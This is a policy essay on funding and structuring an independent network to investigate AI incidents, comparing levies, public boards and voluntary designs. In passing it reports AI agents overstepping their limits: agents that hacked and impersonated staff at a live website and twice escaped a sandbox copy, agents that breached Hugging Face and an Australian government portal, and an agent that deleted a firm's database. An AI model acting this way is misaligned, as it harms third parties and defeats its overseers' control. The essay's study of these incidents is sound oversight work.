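On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Many fact-checkers depended on the programme for revenue. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries, found that Meta provided an average of 45.5% of their revenue in 2024 and 34.3% in 2025.

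Those averages are probably too high, because the 2025 figures for all sources add up to about 128%. The more detailed answers are a better guide. Of 85 organisations that described their income from Meta, 38% got more than half of their revenue from it and 21% got more than three-quarters.

Only the American part of the programme closed, but 45% of the organisations surveyed reported lower revenue in 2025. Some 38% cut full-time staff, while 23% added full-time staff. Two-thirds (67%) described their finances as vulnerable, and another 9% said they were in crisis, meaning they had trouble paying staff or might close within six months. Three-quarters of the organisations had budgets below $500,000.

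Funding also fell because TikTok paid fact-checkers less and the US government closed its foreign aid agency, which had supported journalism in poorer countries. Fact-checkers were already worried about money before most of these losses arrived. Poynter (2025) reported that close to 90% of fact-checkers named financial sustainability as a top challenge in a survey taken a few weeks after Zuckerberg's announcement. The share was the same a year later.

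Most fact-checking projects have survived so far. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted more than 30 that stopped publishing in 2025 and 10 that started. By June 2026, 437 were active, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Logically Facts, in Ireland, closed after losing its income from both Meta and TikTok. Surviving projects may also do less. The share of organisations that checked claims about climate science fell from 75% to 56% in a year, although the International Fact-Checking Network could not tell whether budget cuts were the reason.

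More cuts may follow. In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, a step towards replacing its fact-checking programme there. Its Oversight Board objected that the notes often rely on fact-checks, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). If so, Meta could weaken the free notes by no longer paying for the fact-checks behind them. The board, which Meta also funds, could only urge the company to reconsider on this matter.

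Meta mostly paid the fact-checkers to check what its users posted. An AI verification network paid directly by one large developer would be in a worse position, because it would be investigating the company that pays it.

### The cost of being sued

Of the organisations in the 2026 survey, 20.4% faced legal action over their journalism in 2025, up from 16.4% a year earlier. Even a weak lawsuit can harm a small organisation, which may have to pay a lawyer for months before a judge dismisses the case.

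Fact-checkers have partly dealt with this by pooling money. Poynter (2022) announced a legal support fund, with Meta as a partner, that offered each eligible applicant up to $40,000 to hire a media lawyer. A committee of at least 11 representatives scores each request, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *Legal Defense Fund* page. The $40,000 could pay for a reply to a threatening letter or an early attempt to have a case dismissed. A lawsuit that went to trial in the United States could cost many times more, and a network that publishes findings about some of the world's richest companies should plan for that expense.

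### Fees that companies must pay

Under a 1992 US law, drug companies pay the FDA to review their products. In fiscal year 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data, and companies also pay a yearly fee for drugs already on sale. These fees cover roughly two-thirds of what the FDA spends on regulating human medicines. A company must pay before the review starts and gets no refund if the FDA rejects the drug, so it can't punish a reviewer by withholding the fee.

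The industry instead influences the deadlines that the FDA commits to in return for the fees, such as deciding on 90% of standard applications within ten months. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the next set of commitments with the companies that pay.

Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. This suggests reviewers rushed, though FDA staff disputed the data. In 2002, Congress's auditors had found a much smaller change after the fees began. For safety reasons, companies later withdrew 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and about 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after, a difference of a few drugs.

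Faster approval also helps patients waiting for a drug that works. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals these fees funded had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

None of this shows that the FDA favours the companies that pay it. The deadlines, extra staff and fees arrived together, so it is hard to say which changed the decisions. But the companies do get a regular say in what the regulator promises to do, and they have asked for speed. The equivalent in an AI network would be a promise to close cases within 60 days, which a developer could exploit by sending its records on day 55. The companies that pay should have no part in setting the network's targets.

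### Selling a dictionary

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the VigiBase database, is a self-financing Swedish foundation. Its main income comes from licences for WHODrug, a dictionary of medicines. People in a clinical trial may be taking a painkiller that has a different brand name in each country, and the dictionary gives all those names the same code. Drug companies and the firms that run trials for them buy licences because they need consistent data for regulators.

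The centre's customers therefore make the products that its analysts study. The risk from this conflict of interest is limited, because the income is spread over many customers and a company that cancelled its licence in anger would still need to code its trial data.

An AI network could similarly sell a dictionary of AI systems that records which model version each product used on each date. Investigators need this record anyway, and insurers might pay for it. Sales would not fund much at first, though. Drug companies buy WHODrug largely because regulators expect well-coded data, and no regulator yet expects anything like it for AI.

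### Public budgets

Congress gave the NTSB $145 million for fiscal year 2025, up from $129.3 million two years earlier, and the president requested the same amount for 2026. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) states that this pays for 445 full-time posts, but that retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze had left the agency with 412 employees by June 2025. They handle more than 1,300 new accidents a year and support over 200 foreign investigations.

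The NTSB said it requested $3 million less than Congress had authorised because it was having difficulty hiring. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said full staffing would be 485 to 500 people and that some who left for private companies could "make millions of dollars", according to Flying's *No DOGE Cuts at NTSB, Chair Says*. An AI incident network would find it at least as hard to keep its investigators.

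The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates explosions and leaks at chemical plants, shows how easily a smaller agency can be threatened with closure. It costs about $14 million a year. The Trump administration repeatedly proposed closing it between 2017 and 2021, and did so again in its 2026 budget, but Congress kept funding it.

The proposals failed but still did harm. The board's inspector general warned in 2018 that uncertainty about the board's future made it harder to hire and keep staff. Engineers who have other job options have good reason to avoid an agency that might not exist next year. A company under investigation also has some reason to stall, since the agency might close before the investigation ends.

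Unlike donations, public money usually comes with a statute and powers to demand evidence, and taxpayers have no stake in a particular finding. A public board for AI would need funding for several years at a time, so that a president or committee chair could not threaten to cut it every year.

### Donations and unpaid work

METR worked at OpenAI on its usual terms, accepting free computing but no payment. It relies on donations from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office, and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. That rule seems to have become stricter, since METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such gifts within limits. Barnes also described METR as "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

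The free computing is harder to avoid. A company that gives an evaluator credits worth hundreds of thousands of dollars is supporting it even if no money changes hands, and can withdraw that support at any time. METR discloses the credits, so readers can take them into account, but a network that can afford its own computing should pay for it.

Donors currently have plenty of money for this work. METR's *Updates* page records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, for purposes that include investigating incidents. Many donors to AI safety organisations worry about catastrophe, so they may care more about an agent that escapes its test environment than about one that loses a small firm's customer records. Some may also own shares in AI companies. A network should publish its large donors' names and ask them about any such shares.

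The AI Incident Database operates on much less. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs it with donations, volunteers and borrowed staff. The database's *About* page credits the Digital Safety Research Institute with "substantial support" and lists four of its engineers. McGregor ended the June 2026 note on the database's first eight years with an appeal for donations. This has been enough to maintain an archive that researchers around the world use, but the database might struggle to keep up if the institute needed its engineers back or the lead editor took another job. Volunteers would also be a poor choice for reviewing confidential evidence, since few people can leave their jobs for six weeks to read session records in a locked room.

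### A budget for a small network

Handling 1,000 reports a year under the sorting rule described earlier would take between 13 and 14 full-time investigators. The table gives a rough budget for 14 investigators and eight other staff: a director, a case coordinator, two lawyers, two security engineers, an editor and an accountant. All the amounts are assumptions, some guided by the NTSB's spending.

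| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 14 at $300,000, including benefits | $4.2 million |
| Other staff | 8 at $200,000, including benefits | $1.6 million |
| Computing | 2 investigations at $400,000, 8 at $50,000, and $200,000 for everything else | $1.4 million |
| Offices | 22 people at $25,000 | $0.55 million |
| Secure facilities | Locked reading rooms, offline computers, outside security tests | $0.45 million |
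| Legal defence | 20% chance of a lawsuit costing $1.5 million | $0.3 million |
| Travel, translation and outside experts | | $0.5 million |
| Contingency | 10% of the above | $0.9 million |
| Total | | $9.9 million |

Pay is the largest cost and the least certain. The NTSB's budget averages about $237,000 in pay and benefits per post. AI specialists cost more, and METR advertises salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. If investigators cost $500,000 each, the total would rise to about $13 million.

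Computing costs vary widely between cases. The $400,000 in the table is the cost of computing for the Hugging Face investigation, far more than its three investigators would earn in six days. Most cases would involve far fewer records. If developers donated all the computing, the network would save about 16% of its budget, which seems too little to justify depending on the companies it investigates.

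The 22 people would hold confidential files from several competing developers, which justifies a security budget that may look generous for a team that size. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Legal defence needs more than the yearly amount in the table. Setting aside $300,000 a year would take five years to build up $1.5 million, the assumed cost of one lawsuit. If the chance of being sued is 20% each year, the chance of at least one lawsuit in those five years is:

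1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

The network would therefore probably face its first lawsuit before it had saved enough to pay for its defense. It should start with a reserve of $1.5 million or buy insurance that covers the same risk.

The budget also shows why the parties can't pay for most cases themselves. An hour of an investigator's time costs about $386, including a share of other salaries and rent but not computing. A review by two members taking 80 hours in total would cost about $31,000. That is most of what the firm in the deleted-records case might have lost, so the firm would be foolish to pay for a review that could go against it. The vendor could afford the review, but it would then be the network's customer. Most of the benefit of a review goes to other firms that use the same agent and could avoid the same loss, which is a good argument for paying from a common fund.

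### How a levy could cover it

A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry for a particular purpose. Suppose a law charged AI developers 0.01% of their AI revenue above $500 million a year. If revenue above that threshold totaled $100 billion across all developers, the levy would raise $10 million, slightly more than the network needs. A higher rate in the first two years could pay for the legal reserve and build up savings.

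| Year | Rate | Money raised | Money spent | Left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | $20 million | $11.4 million, including the legal reserve | $8.6 million |
| 2 | 0.02% | $20 million | $9.9 million | $18.7 million |
| 3 | 0.01% | $10 million | $9.9 million | $18.8 million |

From the end of the second year, the fund could keep the network running for almost two years even if the levy stopped. That would give the network time to survive a court challenge or a budget that cut its funding.

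At the lower rate, a developer with $30.5 billion of AI revenue would pay $3 million a year, and one with $1.5 billion would pay $100,000. The money would go into a single fund, so no investigator's salary would come from an identifiable company. Trustees with no ties to the industry would award four-year grants to the member organisations, with a quarter of the grants up for renewal each year. The trustees would use outside reviewers to judge members on the quality of their past work, and would have no say in which cases the network opened or what it found. In return, the developers would receive only audited accounts.

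Until such a law exists, donors could pay for a trial. Three years would cost a little over $31 million, including the legal reserve. That total is less than half of what METR raised in six months.

### Objections to a levy

The most obvious worry is capture, in which the network comes to serve the companies that pay for it. Under this design, a harsh finding would barely affect the network's income. If a report cost the largest developer a tenth of its revenue, or about $3 billion, the levy would raise $300,000 less, which the fund's savings could easily cover. The companies could still lobby for a lower rate. Experience with drug fees suggests fixing the rate in law with no expiry date, so that the industry has no regular opportunity to negotiate better terms. This would also make a wasteful network harder to close, so the law should require an outside audit every few years.

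A secure income also tempts a network to grow by classifying more incidents as severe, since full investigations take up most of the budget. The trustees should cap total spending, and the random checks of logged incidents should be matched by checks for cases that members investigated too heavily.

The levy itself would hardly affect small developers' ability to compete with large ones, because companies below the threshold would pay nothing and those just above it would pay very little. Answering requests for evidence could cost a start-up much more than the levy, which is another reason to ask for as little as the dispute requires. The threshold does leave a gap, because a developer that gives its models away may have almost no revenue and so would contribute nothing towards investigating what they do. The law could cover part of this gap by also charging the companies that sell access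 to such models.

Collecting the money across borders would be the hardest part. No American or European agency can easily charge a developer in China, and a country that charged only its own companies would put them at a small disadvantage. A government could instead charge for sales to customers within its territory, wherever the developer was based. Several countries have tried to tax large technology companies this way, and the United States has threatened tariffs in response. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 to restart trade talks. A levy of 0.01% is much smaller than those taxes, which are typically a few per cent of revenue, but it could still provoke the same response.

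Shipping offers a more encouraging precedent. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay for damage from tanker spills with contributions from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. Member states report how much oil each company received, and the funds bill the companies. The system works even though the United States never joined. An AI fund could also begin with a few willing countries and bill companies based on their sales there. Its income would be smaller at first, and it would have to decide whether to investigate incidents in countries that contribute nothing.

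## Proposed designs for AI compared

A network needs more than fair reviewers and steady funding to make a vendor open its session record. The designs that lawmakers, researchers and companies have proposed for AI differ most in how they would handle a vendor's refusal. Some would create a board with subpoena power or require developers to admit outside investigators, while others rely on cooperation.

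### Bills for a federal board

Senator Ed Markey's bill of September 2026 follows the NTSB's design most closely. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations whose five members would have the same appointment process, five-year terms and party limit as the NTSB's. The board could subpoena witnesses, would employ its own engineers and forensic experts, and would not assign legal fault.

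The board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It would also examine near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. This trigger may not cover the Hugging Face attack, which helped to prompt the bill. Hugging Face is a private company. The US government counts information technology as critical infrastructure, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a platform for sharing models doesn't qualify. The trigger would almost certainly not cover the deletion of PocketOS's database, because it involved no hacking.

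On 17 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026). The bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The board would "determine root causes" and recommend ways to prevent similar incidents.

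The bill came during a run of technical failures. Within six days, Microsoft's email service had problems for most of a day, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking, and a classified network at the National Security Agency went down. Microsoft said that AI tools had not caused its outage. *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) mentions a growing suspicion that the use of AI, and a rush to patch flaws that AI had discovered, caused the failures. Each organisation explained its own outage, but no federal agency published a joint account of them. A board could test that suspicion, which the organisations have little reason to pursue themselves.

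The old Cyber Safety Review Board would have been poorly suited to help because it could examine only incidents assigned by the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director, and none of its three reviews concerned an accidental outage. A new board should be able to open its own cases. Putting it inside CISA carries a risk, since the agency has had no permanent head since January 2025. Even if a statute prevented the board's abolition by memo, its parent agency could still leave the board's posts empty.

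Another bill, which Senator Warner's office (2026) published in July, would give the secretary of commerce 90 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. The bill covers models that perform well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

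Warner's board would sit inside the Commerce Department and Markey's would coordinate with its secretary, so either could soon have to judge the department's own claims. On 12 June 2026 the department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Because it could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. An outside examiner could probably have tested within days how far the bypass worked. Foreign governments might not have trusted an answer from either board because of its ties to the department that issued the order.

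Researchers have proposed similar bodies in less detail. CSET wants companies to file standard reports covering the type of incident, the harm, the technical data and the people affected. An independent agency would then uncover facts that nobody could discern when the report was filed. Arnold and Llerena also proposed a federal board modelled on the NTSB.

Markey's bill and the ROOT CAUSE Act are both in committee. They lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. The bills may find more support next year. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI safety caucus in November (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). House Democrats have also signalled that they will investigate AI companies and push for new rules (Johnson,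 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

Even if a bill passes, the board it creates may need to be redesigned later. Herr (2024), a researcher at the Atlantic Council think tank, told the Senate that the United States first set up an aviation investigation body in the 1920s. The current one did not emerge until the 1970s, after long fights over its membership, size and independence.

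Subpoena power is likely to cause a similar dispute. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Herr wanted it for cyber investigations because companies may withhold information to protect their profits, but another witness disagreed. Opponents usually argue that a company facing a subpoena sends its lawyers instead of its engineers. The NTSB's experience suggests that a board can have subpoena power and still get cooperation, since manufacturers join its investigations voluntarily even though it could compel them to produce evidence.

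### A duty to admit outside investigators

Legislators could also leave investigations to outside specialists and require developers to give them access. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, took this approach in its September 2026 brief, which makes seven recommendations for improving state and EU reporting laws. The table applies each recommendation to the Hugging Face attack.

| GovAI's recommendation | What it might have changed |
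|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | OpenAI might have had to report the message board that its staff saw in late May |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The law would clearly have applied to a test of an unreleased model |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Investigators would not have needed OpenAI's invitation |
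| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face might have learned much sooner whose agents were attacking it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators might have been able to read the earlier message board |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI would have risked less by disclosing the warnings of May and June |
| Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons | Someone outside OpenAI might have checked its fixes before it restarted the tests on 7 July |

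The requirement for independent investigations would make the most difference, but its value depends on details a legislature would have to settle. If the developer could still choose the investigators, set their questions and redact their report, the law would only make the July arrangement compulsory. At a minimum, someone other than the developer should appoint the investigators, who should have a legal right to complete records for the whole period they consider relevant.

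Other groups want outside checks to begin before anything goes wrong. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in a 16 September letter asking Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits of AI models. The signatories also want Congress to set minimum standards that states can exceed.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would instead override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. The sponsor's summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the three laws the bill would override. The bill would leave in place state laws of general application, rules for companies that deploy AI, protections for minors and states' own AI purchasing rules. The firm in the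 deleted-records case would therefore keep its ordinary legal claims.

The bill would also create a confidential channel for incident reports from developers and the public. An engineer could presumably use it as a member of the public, but the same commentary notes that the bill does not protect whistleblowers. An engineer who reported an employer's incident would have to rely on other laws for protection from dismissal. Federal officials might therefore receive many reports from companies but very few from the employees who could best contradict them.

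Duties on large developers also miss incidents that involve no large developer. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. No vendor would hold a session record of such an attack, so a law requiring developers to preserve logs would not help investigators, who would have to depend on evidence from the victims' machines.

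### Licensed private verifiers

Under a licensing scheme, a government approves private organisations that meet its standards, and companies hire one to check their systems. The government could use specialists whose salaries it could not match, and withdraw the licence of any organisation that did careless work. Connecticut plans a pilot of this kind from 2027 to 2030.

Letting AI developers choose their own verifiers could repeat a problem with credit rating agencies. US regulators had officially recognised the main agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, but the banks that issued mortgage securities selected and paid them. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. A developer choosing among licensed verifiers would have the same incentive as the banks to pick a lenient one. A state could prevent this by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from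 a common fund, but doing so would create most of a verification network.

Insurers might be better customers than developers. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, points out that fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because nobody else was testing whether new electrical devices would cause fires. Insurers want honest answers about which products fail, because a flattering answer costs them money later. But after a loss, each insurer has a stake in who is blamed. In the deleted-records case, the firm's insurer would want to recover its money from the vendor, and the vendor's insurer would want to blame the employee. Insurers are therefore better suited to funding general testing than adjudication.

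### Networks without governments

In a 2017 study commissioned by Microsoft, the research organisation RAND proposed a consortium to identify who was behind major cyberattacks. Technical experts from companies and universities would join specialists in law and policy, and governments would have no formal representation. The consortium would investigate with the victim's cooperation and publish its findings and methods. RAND reasoned that governments often accuse each other without showing their evidence, so an accusation from a non-government body that did show it would be more credible.

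That design would probably have failed in July 2026, because Hugging Face could not tell from its own records whose agents had attacked it. A consortium working only from the victim's side would have needed OpenAI to come forward.

Companies already share some information among themselves. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This arrangement can spread warnings quickly, and engineers may speak more freely to other companies than to the public. It cannot settle a dispute with a customer, who does not take part and may never learn what the companies discussed.

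Two small organisations went further in November 2026. Neely describes how Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm, had given AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of the research group Epoch AI for benchmark answers that did not exist. They tried to insert commands into its database and impersonated its staff by name. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, they recognised it as a copy and twice got back to the live site.

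No regulator required a report, but both organisations published one on the same day. Trajectory admitted that its oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before such tests, monitor them and report fully afterwards. Neely believes each side behaved well because it was certain the other would publish.

This model suits cases where both sides hold records and neither expects to be sued. Readers can compare the two accounts, and a network would only need to check the points where they differ. But in this case nobody was harmed, and both organisations benefit from a reputation for careful research. A vendor facing a €40,000 claim has much less to gain from admitting fault, and its customer may have no logs worth publishing.

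Governments are also building their own channels. In September 2026, the United States announced one with China for AI incidents. It could become more than a telephone line if it followed the example of the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Under that agreement, naval officers from both sides met every year to review collisions and near misses, away from broader political disputes. Similar meetings on AI could establish a few shared facts, but neither government is likely to give the other a developer's logs, and private victims would not take part.

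### Two cases under three designs

The deleted-records case is small, private and hard to settle without the vendor's session record. A real example of a cross-border attack by agents occurred in June 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the Australian government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. According to Johnson's September article, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general email inbox.

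#### A single national board

An American board like Markey's would probably decline the deleted-records case because the deletion was not an attack, no critical infrastructure failed, and the firm is in Portugal. A board with broader criteria could accept the case, but would rarely choose a small firm's database over a failure that grounded thousands of flights. The board's subpoenas also might not reach the vendor, which is in Canada.

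The Australian breach looks more suitable, because OpenAI is in the United States and a subpoena could obtain its transcripts. But the portal is neither a US federal system nor American infrastructure, so the case might fall outside the board's remit. Australia could set up its own board, which would have the portal's logs but not OpenAI's. The two boards would then need something like the aviation treaty's rules to combine their evidence.

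A board would also be slow to reach a final answer. After the Alaska Airlines blowout in January 2024, the NTSB published its preliminary facts within about a month but took about 17 months to determine the probable cause. That delay is acceptable when the preliminary facts are enough to make other aircraft safe. But the vendor of an AI agent might have replaced the model several times before a final report appeared.

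#### A loose network

A voluntary network could open the deleted-records case on the day the firm complained by asking both sides to preserve evidence. If the vendor cooperated, two reviewers could finish their 80 hours of work within a few weeks. If it refused, they could confirm that the agent had run the command and report that the vendor was withholding the record that would show why. The firm would then have a published finding to show its customers, but its main question, why the agent ran the command, would remain unanswered.

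In the Australian case, the network's Australian member would lead and its American member would have a seat. The network could have improved on what happened just by keeping a list of contacts, so that OpenAI knew whom to tell. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, published a report on this kind of cross-border infrastructure in 2026. OpenAI might well have shared its transcripts, as it did after the Hugging Face attack. The investigation of that attack took four weeks from agreement to publication, far less than a board would need, but OpenAI decided its scope.

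#### A network backed by a public body

In this design, members would still sort and review the cases and write the findings. If a company refused a member's request for a record, the member could ask a public body in the company's country to demand it. The public body would check that the request was relevant and no broader than necessary, and would decide for itself whether to act, but it would have no say in the finding.

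In the deleted-records case, the Portuguese lead would ask the Canadian member, which would apply to a Canadian authority. This should be much quicker than a formal request between governments. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence in criminal cases. The vendor might delete its session record after one month, so the public body should be able to order the vendor to keep it immediately and consider disclosure later. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, already provides for urgent preservation across borders in criminal investigations.

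If investigators had the power to demand records, vendors would often hand them over without being forced. A vendor that expects to lose a dispute over a single session record has little reason to pay lawyers to delay the result. Had investigators held this power in the Australian case, OpenAI could still have redacted some details for security, but it could not have limited them to a few weeks of data.

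The extra cost would be modest. The network described earlier would carry out 60 full investigations and two-member reviews a year. If companies refused to provide records in 20 of these, and each demand took 60 hours of a lawyer's time, the demands would take 1,200 hours, less than one lawyer's working year. If two companies a year went to court at a cost of $500,000 each, the court cases would add $1 million. With $200,000 for the lawyer, the annual budget would rise by 12%, from $9.9 million to $11.1 million.

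| | Single national board | Loose network | Network backed by a public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | First facts in about a month, cause in a year or more | Weeks, if both sides cooperate | Weeks, or many months if a company goes to court |
| Access | Strong at home, weak abroad | Whatever the parties choose to share | Strong in each country with a partner body |
| Legitimacy | A legal mandate, which foreigners may distrust | Mixed membership and open methods, but no mandate | A mandate for obtaining evidence, and separate authors for the findings |
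| Political pressure | One government can starve or empty it | No government can close all of it, but donors can | A government can block demands but not the report |
| Yearly cost | About $14 million, if it matched the US Chemical Safety Board | About $9.9 million | About $11.1 million |

The costs cover different kinds of work. The Chemical Safety Board investigates a few serious accidents, while most of the network's 240 reviews and investigations would be short.

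Resistance to political pressure also depends on what counts as survival. Suppose any organisation of this kind has a 10% chance each year of losing its funding or its legal status. The chance that a single board closes within five years is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

If a network has six members with independent risks of this size, the chance that all six close within five years is 0.41^6, or about 0.5%, but the chance that at least one closes is about 96%. Losing its American member would also deprive the network of its best route to the records of OpenAI and Anthropic. The risks would not be independent if the members shared a main donor.

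### What critics could say against each

Critics of a national board could argue that it would investigate the wrong incidents. Its members would face pressure to take the cases that Congress and the newspapers were discussing, and the bills' emphasis on cyberattacks would add to that pressure. Investigators might learn more about how agents go wrong from thousands of small failures than from one spectacular break-in. Supporters can answer that aviation safety improved through detailed study of individual crashes, but that answer works only if the board can choose its cases and other bodies collect the small ones.

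A loose network has a worse problem, because it could punish vendors for being open. A vendor that shared everything might receive a long report on its mistakes, while one that refused would get only a sentence about missing records. Other vendors would notice and have a reason to refuse too. The network could partly correct this by stating any refusal at the start of its report, and by asking large customers to buy only from vendors that cooperate. Neither measure would do much against a developer whose customers had no other supplier.

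Public backing would bring the state into a body that people trusted because it was private. Chinese developers might reasonably refuse to share anything with an American member that could call on federal subpoenas. Engineers might say less in interviews if they thought a legal demand could follow. An official could also decline to demand records from a politically favoured company and never explain why, so the law should require a written reason for every refusal within a fixed time and let the network publish it.

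Some opponents would say these bodies are unnecessary because courts and regulators can already do the work. House Republicans have complained that the federal government is not enforcing existing laws, according to Johnson's December article. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's reporting law as a way for government bodies to check companies' claims about risk. The state could expand that role without creating a new body.

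The deleted-records case partly supports this objection. If the lost customer records contained personal data, European law would probably treat the deletion as a data breach, even though nobody stole anything. The firm might have to notify Portugal's data protection authority within 72 hours, and the authority could demand information from the firm and from the vendor that processed the data for it. A public body may therefore already have the power to obtain the session record, although it could have difficulty enforcing a demand in Canada.

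But the authority would ask whether the firm and vendor had protected people's data. It could fine both without deciding whether the employee's instruction or the agent's error caused the deletion. A court would decide that only if someone sued and the parties did not settle. If they settled, they would probably keep the terms and the evidence confidential, so the next customer would not learn what caused the deletion.

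An AI incident network should defer to institutions that already investigate causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examines some crashes involving automated driving, and a rival inquiry would waste money and confuse witnesses. The network could instead offer the NTSB a specialist in AI logs. Criminal cases need a similar rule. Under US law, if the attorney general decides that a crash may have been an intentional crime, the NTSB must give the FBI priority. The network could likewise pause its interviews when police asked, while continuing to preserve records and study the technical failure.

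If the law allowed it, the data protection authority could also act as a partner, obtaining the session record for its own case and sharing a copy with the network under confidentiality rules. Portugal would then not need a new agency with subpoena power, and the vendor would have to produce the record only once.
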